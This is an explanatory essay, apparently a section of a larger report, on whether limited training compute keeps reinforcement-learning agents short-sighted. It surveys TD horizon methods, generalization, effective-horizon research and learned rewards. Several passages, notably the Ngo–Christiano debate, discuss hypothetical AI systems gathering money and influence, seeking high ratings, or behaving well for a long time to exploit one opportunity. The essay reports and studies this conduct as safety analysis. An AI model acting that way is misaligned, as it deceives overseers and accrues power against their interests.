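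Some of the difficulty lay in the policy rather than the values. On the eight-cube task, a method that only imitates the recorded actions, and so has no value function, also failed until Park and colleagues gave it a hierarchy. Even with perfect Q-values, an agent must still learn which action to take for each combination of state and distant goal, and that mapping gets more complicated as tasks get longer.

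### How many bootstraps a long task needs

The methods differ greatly in how many times in a row they must bootstrap to connect a state with a reward 4,096 steps away.

| Method | Successive bootstraps over 4,096 steps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 4,096 | Errors add up along the chain |
| 64-step TD | 64 | Targets include any bad actions in the recorded steps |
| Ideal divide-and-conquer | 12 | Requires a goal-reaching task and well-placed midpoints |
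| Monte Carlo | 0 | Targets are noisy and measure the recorded behaviour, not the best behaviour |

The number for divide-and-conquer is twelve because doubling a distance of one step twelve times gives 4,096. With a learning rate of 0.1, as in the corridor, the starting state's estimated value would reach half its correct value after about 41,000 passes with one-step targets, 640 with 64-step targets and 7 with Monte Carlo returns. The premise that each pass carries information back by one step is therefore specific to one-step TD, and a developer can remove this limit by changing a single setting.

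Many developers already bootstrap over several steps at a time. Xu and colleagues describe using a small fixed number of steps, larger than one, as standard in deep reinforcement learning. The standard methods on OCBench, a newer robotics benchmark with episodes of up to 5,000 steps, bootstrap once every 200 steps, so 25 bootstraps cover the longest episode.

Longer returns create their own problem when an agent learns from recorded behaviour. Suppose a robot makes a good first move and then stumbles for the next 63 steps. A 64-step target undervalues the good move because it includes the stumbling, although a better policy would have made the same move and then walked on. In the maze that Abraham and colleagues used, n-step TD succeeded 38.4% of the time with n = 4 but only 6.1% with n = 64. This problem keeps developers from making every return as long as possible, and recent work has tried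 to get around it.

### Three recent methods for long tasks

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, replace the chain with divide-and-conquer. Their method applies when the task is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The value of getting from state s to goal g is then γ raised to the number of steps, so the values of two stretches of a route multiply:

V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g)

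Here w is a possible midpoint. If the agent has learned that w is 1,000 steps from s and that g is 1,000 steps from w, it can learn in one update that g is at most 2,000 steps from s. One-step TD would have to cover the whole distance one step at a time.

With a neural network, taking the maximum over thousands of possible midpoints tends to select one whose value the network overestimates. Transitive RL therefore considers only midpoints that lie between the two states on the same recorded path, and it replaces the strict maximum with a softer one. On a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 buttons, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 47% for Monte Carlo and 19% for one-step TD. In the giant maze, it tied with Monte Carlo at 79%. The method assumes that actions have predictable results, and Park, Oberai and colleagues leave open whether it can extend to other kinds of rewards. It therefore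 doesn't yet offer twelve bootstraps for every long task.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* keeps the one-step target and adds penalties for value estimates that are inconsistent across several steps. Acting as well as possible from now on can't be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting as well as possible. Suppose the record shows eight steps with a reward of −1 each, ending in a state worth −100. The value at the start must then be at least −108, so if the network's estimate is −150, a penalty pushes it up. A second penalty pushes down later values that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones.

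With recorded stretches of 64 steps, the method succeeded in the giant maze 75.7% of the time, while one-step TD never did. The method's Q-values also stayed in the possible range. This improvement on a very long task took almost no extra compute per update, because the penalties reuse numbers that the network has already computed. They made each update 4.7% slower on average.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* sets how far the target extends separately for each recorded action. The critic compares the recorded action with several alternatives that a model of the recorded behaviour proposes. If the recorded action is at least as good as the best of them, the target continues through it for another step. If not, the target stops there and bootstraps, so a poor action doesn't lower the target for a good action that came before it. Across six OGBench tasks, Xu and colleagues report an average success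 rate of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the best of the ordinary TD methods they tested.

This happened although 77% of the targets were still one-step and none went further than six steps. The average target was only about 1.3 steps long, so the chain of bootstraps was not much shorter than before. Most of the gain must have come from extending the right targets. The number of bootstraps is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will handle a long task, and someone who saw mostly one-step targets during training would have underestimated this method.

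All three results come from simulated robots or puzzles with large sets of recorded experience. The experiments measured success at reaching goals, not whether agents give up an immediate reward for a distant one. But they show that another algorithm can succeed at long tasks where one-step TD fails, on a similar budget.

### Language models trained on final outcomes

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models has no chain of bootstraps. The standard example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each finished response, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) more likely if its response scored above average and less likely if its response scored below.

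Suppose one of four responses is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so before any rescaling, each token in the correct response gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Even a first token that came 10,000 tokens before the answer gets this credit in the first update. GRPO has no critic whose estimates could lag behind, so the argument from slow bootstrapping doesn't apply to it. When developers do train a critic for a language model, how strong the argument is depends on the target they choose, as it does for a robot.

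GRPO credits every part of a response with the outcome of the whole, so a decisive step and an irrelevant remark get the same credit, and training takes many responses to distinguish them. Long responses also take more compute to generate. Both problems can slow learning a great deal, but nothing in the method requires later tokens to be learned before earlier ones. GRPO does leave out anything that happens after the scored response. The training objective sets that limit, so more compute doesn't remove it.

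## How values spread to states without a chain of updates

Even under one-step TD, a state far from a reward can acquire a good value estimate without a chain of updates reaching it from that reward, if states share the parameters that determine their values. In a table, each state has its own entry, and an update changes only that entry. A neural network computes every estimate from the same weights, so an update at one state also shifts the estimates at others. The premise that each pass carries information about a reward back by one step can therefore fail even with the same learning algorithm.

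### One number for a thousand states

Take a corridor in which every step costs 1, so each reward is −1, with no discounting. A state d steps from the goal has a correct value of −d. Instead of a table, the agent uses a formula with a single adjustable number, w:

V(d) = w · d

The correct w is −1, and the agent starts with w = 0. Suppose it updates only at the last state before the goal. Its estimate there is w and its target is −1, so with α = 0.1 each update is

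w ← w + 0.1(−1 − w)

Every update removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 44 updates, less than 1% of the error is left (0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097), and w is about −0.99. The estimate for the state 1,000 steps away is about −990, also within 1% of its correct value, although the agent may never have visited that state. A table with the same learning rate would need about 10,000 passes along the corridor, or about ten million single updates, to get that close. After 44 passes, its estimate for the distant state would be −4.4.

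Suppose there is an exit beside that distant state, and using it incurs a penalty of 500 and ends the episode. After 44 passes, the agent with the table estimates that walking on will incur a total penalty of 4.4, so it walks on and incurs 1,000. The agent with the formula estimates a penalty of 990 for walking on, so it takes the exit. It accepts a large penalty now to avoid a larger one spread over the next thousand steps, and it learned to do so from 44 updates right next to the goal.

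The formula works because every step carries the same penalty. Suppose instead that a moving walkway covers everything except the last 100 steps, and steps on the walkway carry no penalty. The correct value of the state 1,000 steps away is then −100. Nothing has changed at the last state, so the same 44 updates still give an estimate of −990, and the agent with the formula accepts a penalty of 500 to avoid one of 100. The agent with the table would walk on, which is now the right choice, though only by luck. Generalization has made the agent with the formula sensitive to distant outcomes, but its estimates of them can still be wrong.

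Sharing can also make learning unstable. An update at a state d steps from the goal multiplies the error in w by 1 − 0.1d. This shrinks the error at states fewer than 20 steps from the goal, but at d = 1,000 the factor is −99, so a single update makes the error 99 times larger and reverses its sign. A smaller learning rate or rescaled distances would prevent this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes generalization as the main advantage of replacing a table, and approximation error and instability as the main risk.

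The example also gives the agent its distance from the goal, which is most of what it needs to estimate value. A network that sees camera images or joint angles has to learn a feature that can stand in for distance. In many tasks it plausibly can, since the view from ten metres away resembles the view from eleven. Park and colleagues' combination lock provides the cleanest evidence for a horizon limit in one-step TD, but its states are labelled in random order, so there is no such feature to learn. It therefore can't show how far values would spread in a task where neighbouring states have something useful in common.

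### Distant goals after training on nearby ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their agents receive a goal along with the current state, and many choose the action that minimizes an estimated distance to the goal. This estimate serves as a value function.

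A policy has *horizon generalization* if being optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart is enough to make it optimal for every start and goal, however far apart.

Myers and colleagues link this to *planning invariance*, meaning that the agent picks the same action whether its target is the final goal or a waypoint on the best route there. A driver going from Paris to Marseille by way of Lyon would leave Paris by the same road if Lyon were the destination. Breaking a long trip into short ones does not help an agent with this property.

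They prove that planning invariance can produce horizon generalization if the agent's distances obey the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Under the triangle inequality, going from s to g through w is never shorter than going directly. The distance from s to g may differ from the distance back, as it does with one-way streets.

The proof works by doubling. Suppose the agent is optimal on every trip of fewer than 10 steps. On a trip of fewer than 20 steps, some waypoint about halfway along the best route is within the range the agent already handles. By planning invariance, the agent's first action towards the goal is the same as its first action towards that waypoint, so that action is optimal too. The agent is therefore optimal on trips of fewer than 20 steps, and by the same reasoning on trips of fewer than 40. Seven doublings extend 10 steps to 1,280. Transitive RL also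 doubles distances, but it needs training updates to do so, whereas the doublings here are steps in a proof and require no further training.

The theorem assumes that the agent handles short trips perfectly everywhere, so it doesn't cover regions the agent has never seen. Real agents also make mistakes, and Myers and colleagues expect the success rate to fall each time the distance doubles. They call the fraction that remains after each doubling η. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a network built to obey the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for some networks with a simpler measure of distance. If η stayed constant over ten doublings, to 1,024 times the original distance, the first network would keep about 11% of its success rate and the others about 0.1%.

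In a harder test, Myers and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on starts and goals at most 10 metres apart, then gave it more distant goals. How well a method carried over to longer distances depended on both the learning algorithm and the network's architecture, and none carried over perfectly. In tests of up to 50 metres in a maze and with a simulated humanoid, the network built around the triangle inequality again kept more of its success than a standard one.

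Most of these agents used contrastive learning instead of bootstrapping. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell the states that followed a given action from states that did not. Only one method, soft actor-critic (SAC), used TD, so the results are better evidence about what a network's architecture can contribute than about one-step TD. Myers and colleagues note that TD with a table should have horizon generalization once it has converged, but the compute argument is about agents that have not converged. A suitable architecture might give those agents long-range competence early. In one comparison, the architecture that generalized better over distance also had lower TD errors throughout training, even though neither network was trained on TD errors.

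A developer therefore can't assume that an agent trained only on short trips will fail at longer ones. But these agents, like those in the other goal-reaching experiments, had no smaller reward available along the way.

Developers may also have a reason to prefer short training tasks. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that policies which imitate recorded behaviour became worse at reaching nearby goals when their training goals were farther away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning had a milder version of the same problem. If training on distant goals makes policies worse at reaching nearby ones, developers may train on nearby goals and rely on generalization to distant ones.

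### What short-range critics can pass on

What a critic learns from estimating short-range values may also help it estimate long-range ones. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Short-to-Long* with four value networks that train on the same experience. Their discount factors are 0.75, 11/12, 34/35 and 0.99, which give discount horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its features, the internal signals from which it computes its estimates, to the network with the next longer horizon. The receiving network can use these features but can't alter the network that produced them. Only the network with γ = 0.99 guides the agent's actions, so adding the shorter-horizon networks doesn't make the agent's objective more short-sighted.

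On Atari, this arrangement improved the final score in 40 of 57 games over an agent with a single network of the same design. The median improvement was a modest 0.049 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. In continuous control, where simulated dogs and humanoids learn to walk and run, its return was 12.71 points lower on average over the first half of training and 27.03 points higher over the second half. By the end it was ahead in 465 of 720 matched pairs of runs. Che and colleagues suggest that the short-range features may have to develop before they help.

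The short horizons seem to matter. On Atari, the full method's score averaged about 0.40 over training. The average fell by 0.065 when all four networks used γ = 0.99, and by 0.075 when the three short-range networks kept their random starting weights. A single network of the same total size also did worse.

The networks pass on their features but not their values. The network with γ = 0.99 computes its own targets, so it still has to carry information about distant rewards back to earlier states, which it does by one-step TD in continuous control. The results are therefore not evidence that a critic with accurate short-range values also has accurate long-range values.

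The experiments suggest that a short-range critic may already have learned part of what long-range values require. An inspector who found that a critic's values reached back only ten steps could therefore underestimate how quickly more training would extend them. This inference goes slightly beyond the experiments, because Che and colleagues trained all four networks side by side from the start rather than training a long-range critic on the features of a finished short-range one. They also matched the methods by amount of experience, and four networks need more compute per step than one. On Atari, this added only about 12% to the training time, because running the games took up most of the total.

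### How well TD-trained networks generalize

Two papers from 2020 and 2022 found that networks trained by TD often spread values poorly, which lends some support to the argument that limited training compute keeps learned value functions short-sighted. Both measure *interference*, the effect that an update at one state has on the network's predictions at other states. Some interference is necessary for generalization, but it can also do harm.

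Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained networks on three Atari games and measured how each update affected the errors at states up to 30 steps before and after the updated one. When the targets came from an already trained agent, an update tended to reduce the errors at nearby states, especially those within ten steps. When a network bootstrapped from its own estimates, the reduction was less than a tenth as large and shrank faster with distance.

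Their explanation is that unfinished value estimates give neighbouring states conflicting targets. For example, two rows of estimates could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, with no rewards and no discounting. Neighbouring estimates differ by 1 in both rows, so the TD errors are equally large. In the first row, each estimate is below its target, the next estimate, so raising them all moves each one the right way. In the second row, half of the estimates should rise and half should fall, so moving them together is wrong for half of them. A network trained on such conflicting targets may learn to treat states separately. Updates at neighbouring states agreed more as λ approached 1, which reduces bootstrapping and makes the targets more like Monte Carlo returns.

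Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed mathematically that TD learns jagged parts of a value function before smooth ones. They split the function into patterns across the states. Give each pattern a number p, equal to 1 if it is the same at every state and −1 if it flips sign at each step. In a simplified model of TD with a table, the error in a pattern shrinks with training time t as

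e^(−t(1 − γp))

At γ = 0.99, TD reduces errors that flip sign at each step at a rate of 1.99 and constant errors at a rate of 0.01, so it learns the overall level of the values about 200 times more slowly than their step-to-step variation. Monte Carlo learning reduces all these errors at the same rate. TD learns smooth patterns last, although these are the patterns a neural network extends best to new states.

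This supports the compute argument, but the timing in real networks complicates it. Lyle and colleagues found that DQN's networks began with broad interference, meaning that an update to one state's value also changed the values of many others. In games with frequent rewards, the networks lost much of this interference after about 5 million frames, and their updates came to resemble those of a table. Networks that trained without any reward kept it. A task whose only reward is far away might also preserve broad interference, since to an agent early in training it looks much like a task with no reward. This undermines the assumption that an undertrained network will behave like an undertrained table, although, as the walkway showed, broad interference does not guarantee correct extrapolation.

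Later tests have been more favorable to generalization. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that larger critics generalize better under both TD and Monte Carlo training. It also found that Monte Carlo methods can *stitch*, or combine parts of separate recordings into a route that no single recording contains. People usually credit this ability to bootstrapping. But a Monte Carlo target uses only rewards from its own recording, so the connection between recordings presumably came from the network. Larger networks are not always enough, however, as Park and colleagues' robotics tasks showed.

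Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, used TD outside the value function. They began with policies trained to imitate short recordings. These policies succeeded on only 31% of navigation tasks that required combining several recordings. They then used TD to train a model that predicts which states an agent might reach later, including states reachable only by joining recordings together. When the policies also trained on these predicted states as goals, their success rate rose to 79% on the navigation tasks and from 13% to 52% on robot manipulation tasks. This method does bootstrap, but it passes back information about future states, which someone who inspected only a critic's values would miss.

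How far values spread therefore depends on the network's size and architecture, how often rewards arrive and how much neighbouring states have in common, as well as on the compute budget.

### Whether motives extend from short tasks to long ones

An agent's value estimates and its goals can generalize separately. In the corridor, the objective counted all thousand steps from the beginning, so generalization only gave the agent an earlier estimate of the penalty for those steps and did not change its goal. If developers instead train a system on tasks that last up to 100 days and then give it one that lasts 10,000 days, its training does not settle what it should care about after day 100. The system might pursue some goal over the whole period even if it has no value function.

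The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated this second question online in 2021. Ngo argued that trial and error is very difficult on real-world tasks with slow feedback. He expected developers to teach good reasoning on tasks with fast feedback and then transfer it to slower ones. He saw little reason why the resulting systems would be strongly biased towards goals that are easy to measure.

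Christiano replied with several ways a system that works well over 100 days might also work over 10,000. It could acquire money and other flexible influence today, and tomorrow follow a policy suited to the remaining 9,999 days. It could apply a short-term predictor repeatedly to predict further ahead. It could deduce which actions are good over the longer period. Or it could learn to group seconds into minutes and days into weeks, then group months into years the same way.

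Christiano also made an argument from selection. If developers train on tasks of 3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes and so on, they gradually eliminate ways of reasoning that don't extend to longer tasks. He therefore feared that AI systems would eventually plan over longer periods than any in their training, and that many would pursue goals closely related to those they had pursued on short tasks.

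His first route resembles the distance formula in the corridor. Money and influence are useful over almost any period, so a system that has learned to value them on short tasks can also use them to measure progress on long ones. Like the formula, this measure could be wrong in a new setting.

Ngo objected that the long version of a task is usually a different task, with prediction as a possible exception. Reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes has little to do with reducing it over ten years, so it is unclear why a system trained on the first would be motivated to do the second. He thought a general motive to follow instructions was more likely to carry over, because developers could teach it with many varied examples, mostly simulated. He also found it more natural for a system's goals to be about what people want than about reward, because early in training it receives instructions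 but may have no concept of reward.

Christiano answered that a system could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, which fits the same training but might produce quite different behaviour over a long period. He agreed that making money over 100 minutes is unlike making money over a year, but pointed out that the short version is nearly useless. Developers would therefore push towards longer tasks, and any task long enough to be useful would already involve preparing for the future and gaining influence. He also thought the remaining gap was small, since going from one second to one month is a factor of over a million, while going from one month to two years is a factor of 24.

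In later replies about how bad the failures would be, Ngo argued that a system used mainly for individual tasks would need to be quite badly misaligned before it carried out a systematic plan to deceive people. He also thought trial and error over periods of a year was too slow to shape a system's motives much. Christiano worried that developers couldn't easily test for the difference, because a system that wants high ratings would look good for a long time. They did not settle the matter. Ngo had no strong opinion on how likely systems were to become ratings-seekers, and Christiano was unsure whether their estimates differed much.

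Both men expected useful abilities to carry over from short tasks to long ones, and disagreed mainly about motives. If they were right about abilities, short training tasks would be a weak safeguard even for systems without a critic. But abilities don't always carry over. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a language model trained on four-step workflows completed only 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks, while models trained on the longer workflows completed at least 17 of 20 at each length. Because the first model trained on a single length, the experiment doesn't test Christiano's argument about training on longer and longer tasks. It also measured only whether the model could finish the work, not its motives on a longer task.

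## Why long-term success can need little lookahead

An agent can choose well without accurate long-range values, as long as its estimates rank the best action first. In many tasks, it can rank actions correctly using values that assume it will act at random after the current step. These values often take little training to estimate, so an agent trained with little compute can still learn behaviour that earns distant rewards.

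### Choosing by random play

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied the *random policy*, which picks every action with equal probability. Its Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking a certain action now and then acting at random until the end of the episode. Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), estimates these values by trial. It works in deterministic tasks, where the same actions always lead to the same states, and it has two settings, k and m:

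1. From the starting state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average and make its first action the first step of the plan.
4. Replay the plan so far and repeat the search from the state it leads to, until the plan covers the whole episode.

Each random continuation is called a *rollout*. If there are A actions to choose from and an episode lasts T steps, GORP tests A^k sequences at each of T steps, with m episodes of T steps for each sequence. The total number of steps is

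T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The exponent combines the depth of the search with the number of rollouts. Let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy at depth k. The *effective horizon* is then

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

With three actions, for example, a search of depth 2 that needs 27 rollouts per sequence gives 2 + log₃ 27 = 5. In the worst case, an algorithm must try about half of all A^T action sequences. A task with a small effective horizon H needs far less experience, because H replaces T in the exponent.

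### Distant rewards still count

Even when the effective horizon is 5, GORP counts all the rewards in a rollout, not just the next five, and every rollout continues to the end of the episode.

Suppose each step of a 50-step game offers one right action and one wrong action. The player earns a point for every right action before the first mistake, but receives the points only at the end. After a right first action, random play earns about two points on average and never less than one. After a wrong first action, it earns nothing. One rollout per action is therefore enough to find the right one, and the same is true at every later step. The effective horizon is 1, although the reward that decides each choice arrives at step 50. At the start of the game, a planner that counted only the next 49 rewards would score both actions equally.

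Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish the effective horizon from the *effective planning window*, which is how far a planner must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. The two can differ greatly in real games. In the Atari game *Freeway*, the player scores by getting a chicken across a busy road. In a 50-step version, the planning window is 44 steps, but GORP needs a depth of only k = 1 and the effective horizon is at most about 8.

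DQN learned to play this version optimally in fewer than 1.5 million steps, as did Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic. This took little compute, since a run of 5 million steps generally took two to eight hours. DQN learns by one-step TD, the method the compute argument relies on, yet it learned behaviour that accounted for rewards dozens of steps away.

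### When random play gives little information

Now suppose the first wrong action ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 for getting through every step. This is like the earlier corridor with a choice at each step. A depth of k = 1 is still enough in principle. A random rollout can reach the reward only if its first action was right, so the random policy's Q-value is positive for the right action and zero for the wrong one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that k = 1 suffices for any deterministic task whose only reward comes from reaching a goal.

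But the rollouts almost never reach the reward. In a corridor of 20 steps, a rollout that starts with the right action has a 1 in 2¹⁹ (524,288) chance of getting the other 19 right. GORP therefore needs hundreds of thousands of rollouts per action, and the effective horizon is close to 20, the full length of the corridor. With a budget of 5 million steps, GORP can solve corridors up to about 15 steps long, and with 50 million, about 18. As in the earlier corridor, this barrier comes from poor exploration, not slow bootstrapping.

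Other tasks need a deep search no matter how many rollouts the agent uses. For example, a door at the start of the 20-step corridor could give a reward of 0.75 and end the episode. Walking the whole corridor correctly is worth 1, so it is the better choice. But with k = 1, GORP estimates the value of walking on at 1/524,288, and more rollouts only make that estimate more precise. Each extra step of depth doubles the estimate, which is still only 0.5 at k = 19, so GORP takes the door unless it searches all 20 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that some tasks require lookahead to the end of the episode. Even if the door's reward were only 0.001, GORP would need a depth of 11 to choose the corridor.

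Limited training compute is therefore most likely to keep an agent short-sighted when a plan requires giving up a reward now for a later one that only a precise series of actions can bring. Some of the plans that worry safety researchers are like this, such as behaving well for a long time to exploit one opportunity. Gathering money or computer access may be different, because these are useful even if the agent acts clumsily afterwards. For example, if giving up a reward of 0.2 now leads to a state where half of all random continuations earn 1, waiting already has the higher value under a random policy.

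### How often little lookahead is enough

To find out how common these cases are, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. It contains shortened versions of Atari games, levels from the Procgen collection of video games and small gridworlds from MiniGrid. For each task, they used a program to explore every reachable state, which let them calculate the random policy's values exactly. They then gave PPO 5 million steps to find an optimal policy.

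| Best action under the random policy's Q-function | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal (104 tasks) | 80 | 24 |
| Not always optimal (51 tasks) | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks where acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function was optimal, but in only 29% (15 of 51) of the tasks that needed more lookahead. The 36 failures in the second group are consistent with the compute argument, but they don't clearly show short-sightedness, because an agent failed if it missed the highest possible score by even one point. The 15 successes are too many exceptions to rely on limited compute for safety.

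In the other 104 tasks, modest training was usually enough to play optimally to the end of the episode. Some of these tasks reward good actions promptly, so optimal play needs little foresight. But across BRIDGE, the effective horizon was shorter than the planning window in 82% of tasks, which suggests that *Freeway* is not a rare exception.

Slow bootstrapping probably didn't limit the agents. DQN's target network refreshed at least 1,250 times in a full run, and no task lasted more than 200 steps, so information about a reward had time to reach the start of the task. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 of the 155 tasks. Because the tasks were so short, BRIDGE provides little evidence about delays of thousands of steps, where missing reward information could matter more.

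The effective horizon was a good predictor of success. With the best cut-off, chosen after the results were known, it correctly separated PPO's successes from its failures in 86% of tasks, whereas a guess of success every time would have been right in 61%. But calculating it exactly requires a complete map of the task, which developers seldom have. They can't safely extrapolate from a shorter version of the task either, as two of the Atari games show:

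| Steps in the episode | *Breakout*: depth needed | *Breakout*: bound on H | *Freeway*: depth needed | *Freeway*: bound on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 3 | 17.3 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 70 | 40 | 48.5 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 74 | 87.0 | 39 | 55.4 |
| 200 | 105 | 114.9 | 3 | 30.3 |

The depth needed in *Breakout* rises from 3 to 40 when the episode is lengthened from 50 to 70 steps. In *Freeway* it jumps to 39 at 100 steps and falls back to 3 at 200. When the episode stops seems to matter, perhaps because scoring one last point before the end can require exact play. A developer who tested a 50-step version of *Breakout* could not have told from that test how much harder the 70-step version was.

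Training can be fast even when the effective horizon is long, because the measure ignores generalization across states. In *Pong* limited to 30 steps, GORP took more than 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in later rounds, whereas GORP learns every step separately.

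They also ran GORP with k = 1 on seven Atari games with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three others. These games are too large to calculate their effective horizons, but the results suggest that shallow search with random rollouts can also work in much longer episodes.

### Tasks with random events

GORP memorizes a single sequence of actions, which isn't enough in random environments, where the same action can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to these environments with an algorithm called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning).

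SQIRL learns a policy one time step at a time. To learn step i, the agent plays many episodes, following the policy it has already learned for the earlier steps and then acting at random. A neural network learns to predict the total reward from step i + k − 1 to the end of the episode, which gives the random policy's Q-function at that point. The network learns this from Monte Carlo returns, without bootstrapping.

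SQIRL then works back to step i by *fitted Q-iteration*, training the network k − 1 times on targets like those of Q-learning. It fixes the greedy choice at step i before moving to the next step. In the experiments, k was at most 5, so no estimate depended on more than four bootstraps in a row, however long the episode.

For random environments, Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon at depth k as

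H̄_k = k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)

and again take the smallest value over k. Δ_k is the smallest gap anywhere in the task between the value of the best action and that of the next best, after k − 1 steps of value iteration on the random policy's Q-function. The total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four actions and a gap of 1/8, for example, the second term is log₄ 64 = 3. The definition applies only if the greedy choices at that depth are optimal.

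The tests of SQIRL used versions of the BRIDGE tasks in which the previous action had a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of these tasks, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest. Within 5 million steps, PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed.

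A few steps of bootstrapping can therefore be enough for much of what deep reinforcement learning achieves in these games. The comparison somewhat favors SQIRL, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned k and m separately for each task. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding other algorithms rather than a practical replacement. The pattern of successes also doesn't prove that PPO and DQN work in the same way. Repeated actions are also only a mild form of randomness.

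### Shaped rewards and pretrained policies

The effective horizon depends on the rewards and on the policy used to explore, and developers can change both. Suppose the 20-step corridor without the door gives a reward of 1 for every right action instead of a single reward at the end. The best behaviour stays the same, but GORP can now find it with one rollout per action, which takes 800 steps of experience instead of hundreds of millions.

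Adding rewards for progress is called *reward shaping*. A standard form adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ scores how promising a state is. Without discounting, these additions sum over an episode to Φ at the last state minus Φ at the first. A rollout that ends near the goal therefore scores higher than one that ends far away, even if neither reaches it.

In the first paper, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 gridworlds, with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They used the effective horizon to predict how much shaping would change the amount of training needed, then compared the predictions with the actual changes. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is only moderate support. For DQN, the planning window was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70.

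Shaping also typically changed the amount of training needed by a factor of only about 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. But the comparison covered only gridworlds that the algorithm could solve both with and without shaping, so it left out any that became solvable only with shaping, where the effect would have been largest.

A pretrained policy can shorten the effective horizon because its rollouts reach the reward more often. If a policy picks the right action 90% of the time, about one rollout in seven gets through the last 19 steps of the corridor, compared with one in 524,288 for random play. Laidlaw and colleagues tested pretrained policies on 82 BRIDGE tasks and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how pretraining changed the amount of training PPO needed. The Atari policies had learned to imitate human players, and the Procgen policies had trained on 500 other levels.

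Limiting compute in the last stage of training therefore wouldn't restrict everything that determines an agent's foresight. The agent may need only a few more episodes because most of what it needs for long-term success already comes from earlier training or from the people who supplied the demonstrations.

### Rewards that already contain long-term value

People who judge an agent's behaviour can also shape its rewards without meaning to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, even though she may dislike the taste. An assistant that learns rewards from her choices may mistake the long-term value of this choice for an immediate reward and wrongly infer that she enjoys vegetables.

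In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person comparing two short stretches of behaviour judges each by its rewards plus the long-run value of the state where it ends. A common method for learning rewards from human comparisons instead assumes that people count only the rewards within each stretch. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method then learns a reward function equal to the long-run value function plus a constant.

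An agent with this reward function can act far-sightedly while looking only one step ahead. The paper's example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. Suppose each attempt to reach the stepping stone from the common state succeeds one time in 15. At the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. The best policy keeps cycling through the three states and earns about 1.1 per step on average.

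Measured from the common state, the long-run values are about 16.8 for the stepping stone and 18.9 for the goal. An agent that receives these values as rewards, and cares only about the next one, tries to leave the common state and then moves from the stepping stone to the goal, which is the best long-run policy. As with the grandmaster who graded each chess move, the person has already taken the distant reward into account, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, deliberately uses far-sighted human approval in this way.

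A more far-sighted agent would do worse with the same learned rewards. Staying at the stepping stone would earn it a learned reward of 16.8 per step, compared with about 2.1 for going round, so it would stay there forever. Its true reward would then be −1 per step, the worst possible average. In this case short-sightedness protects against a bad outcome, and an agent that learned to look further ahead would lose that protection.

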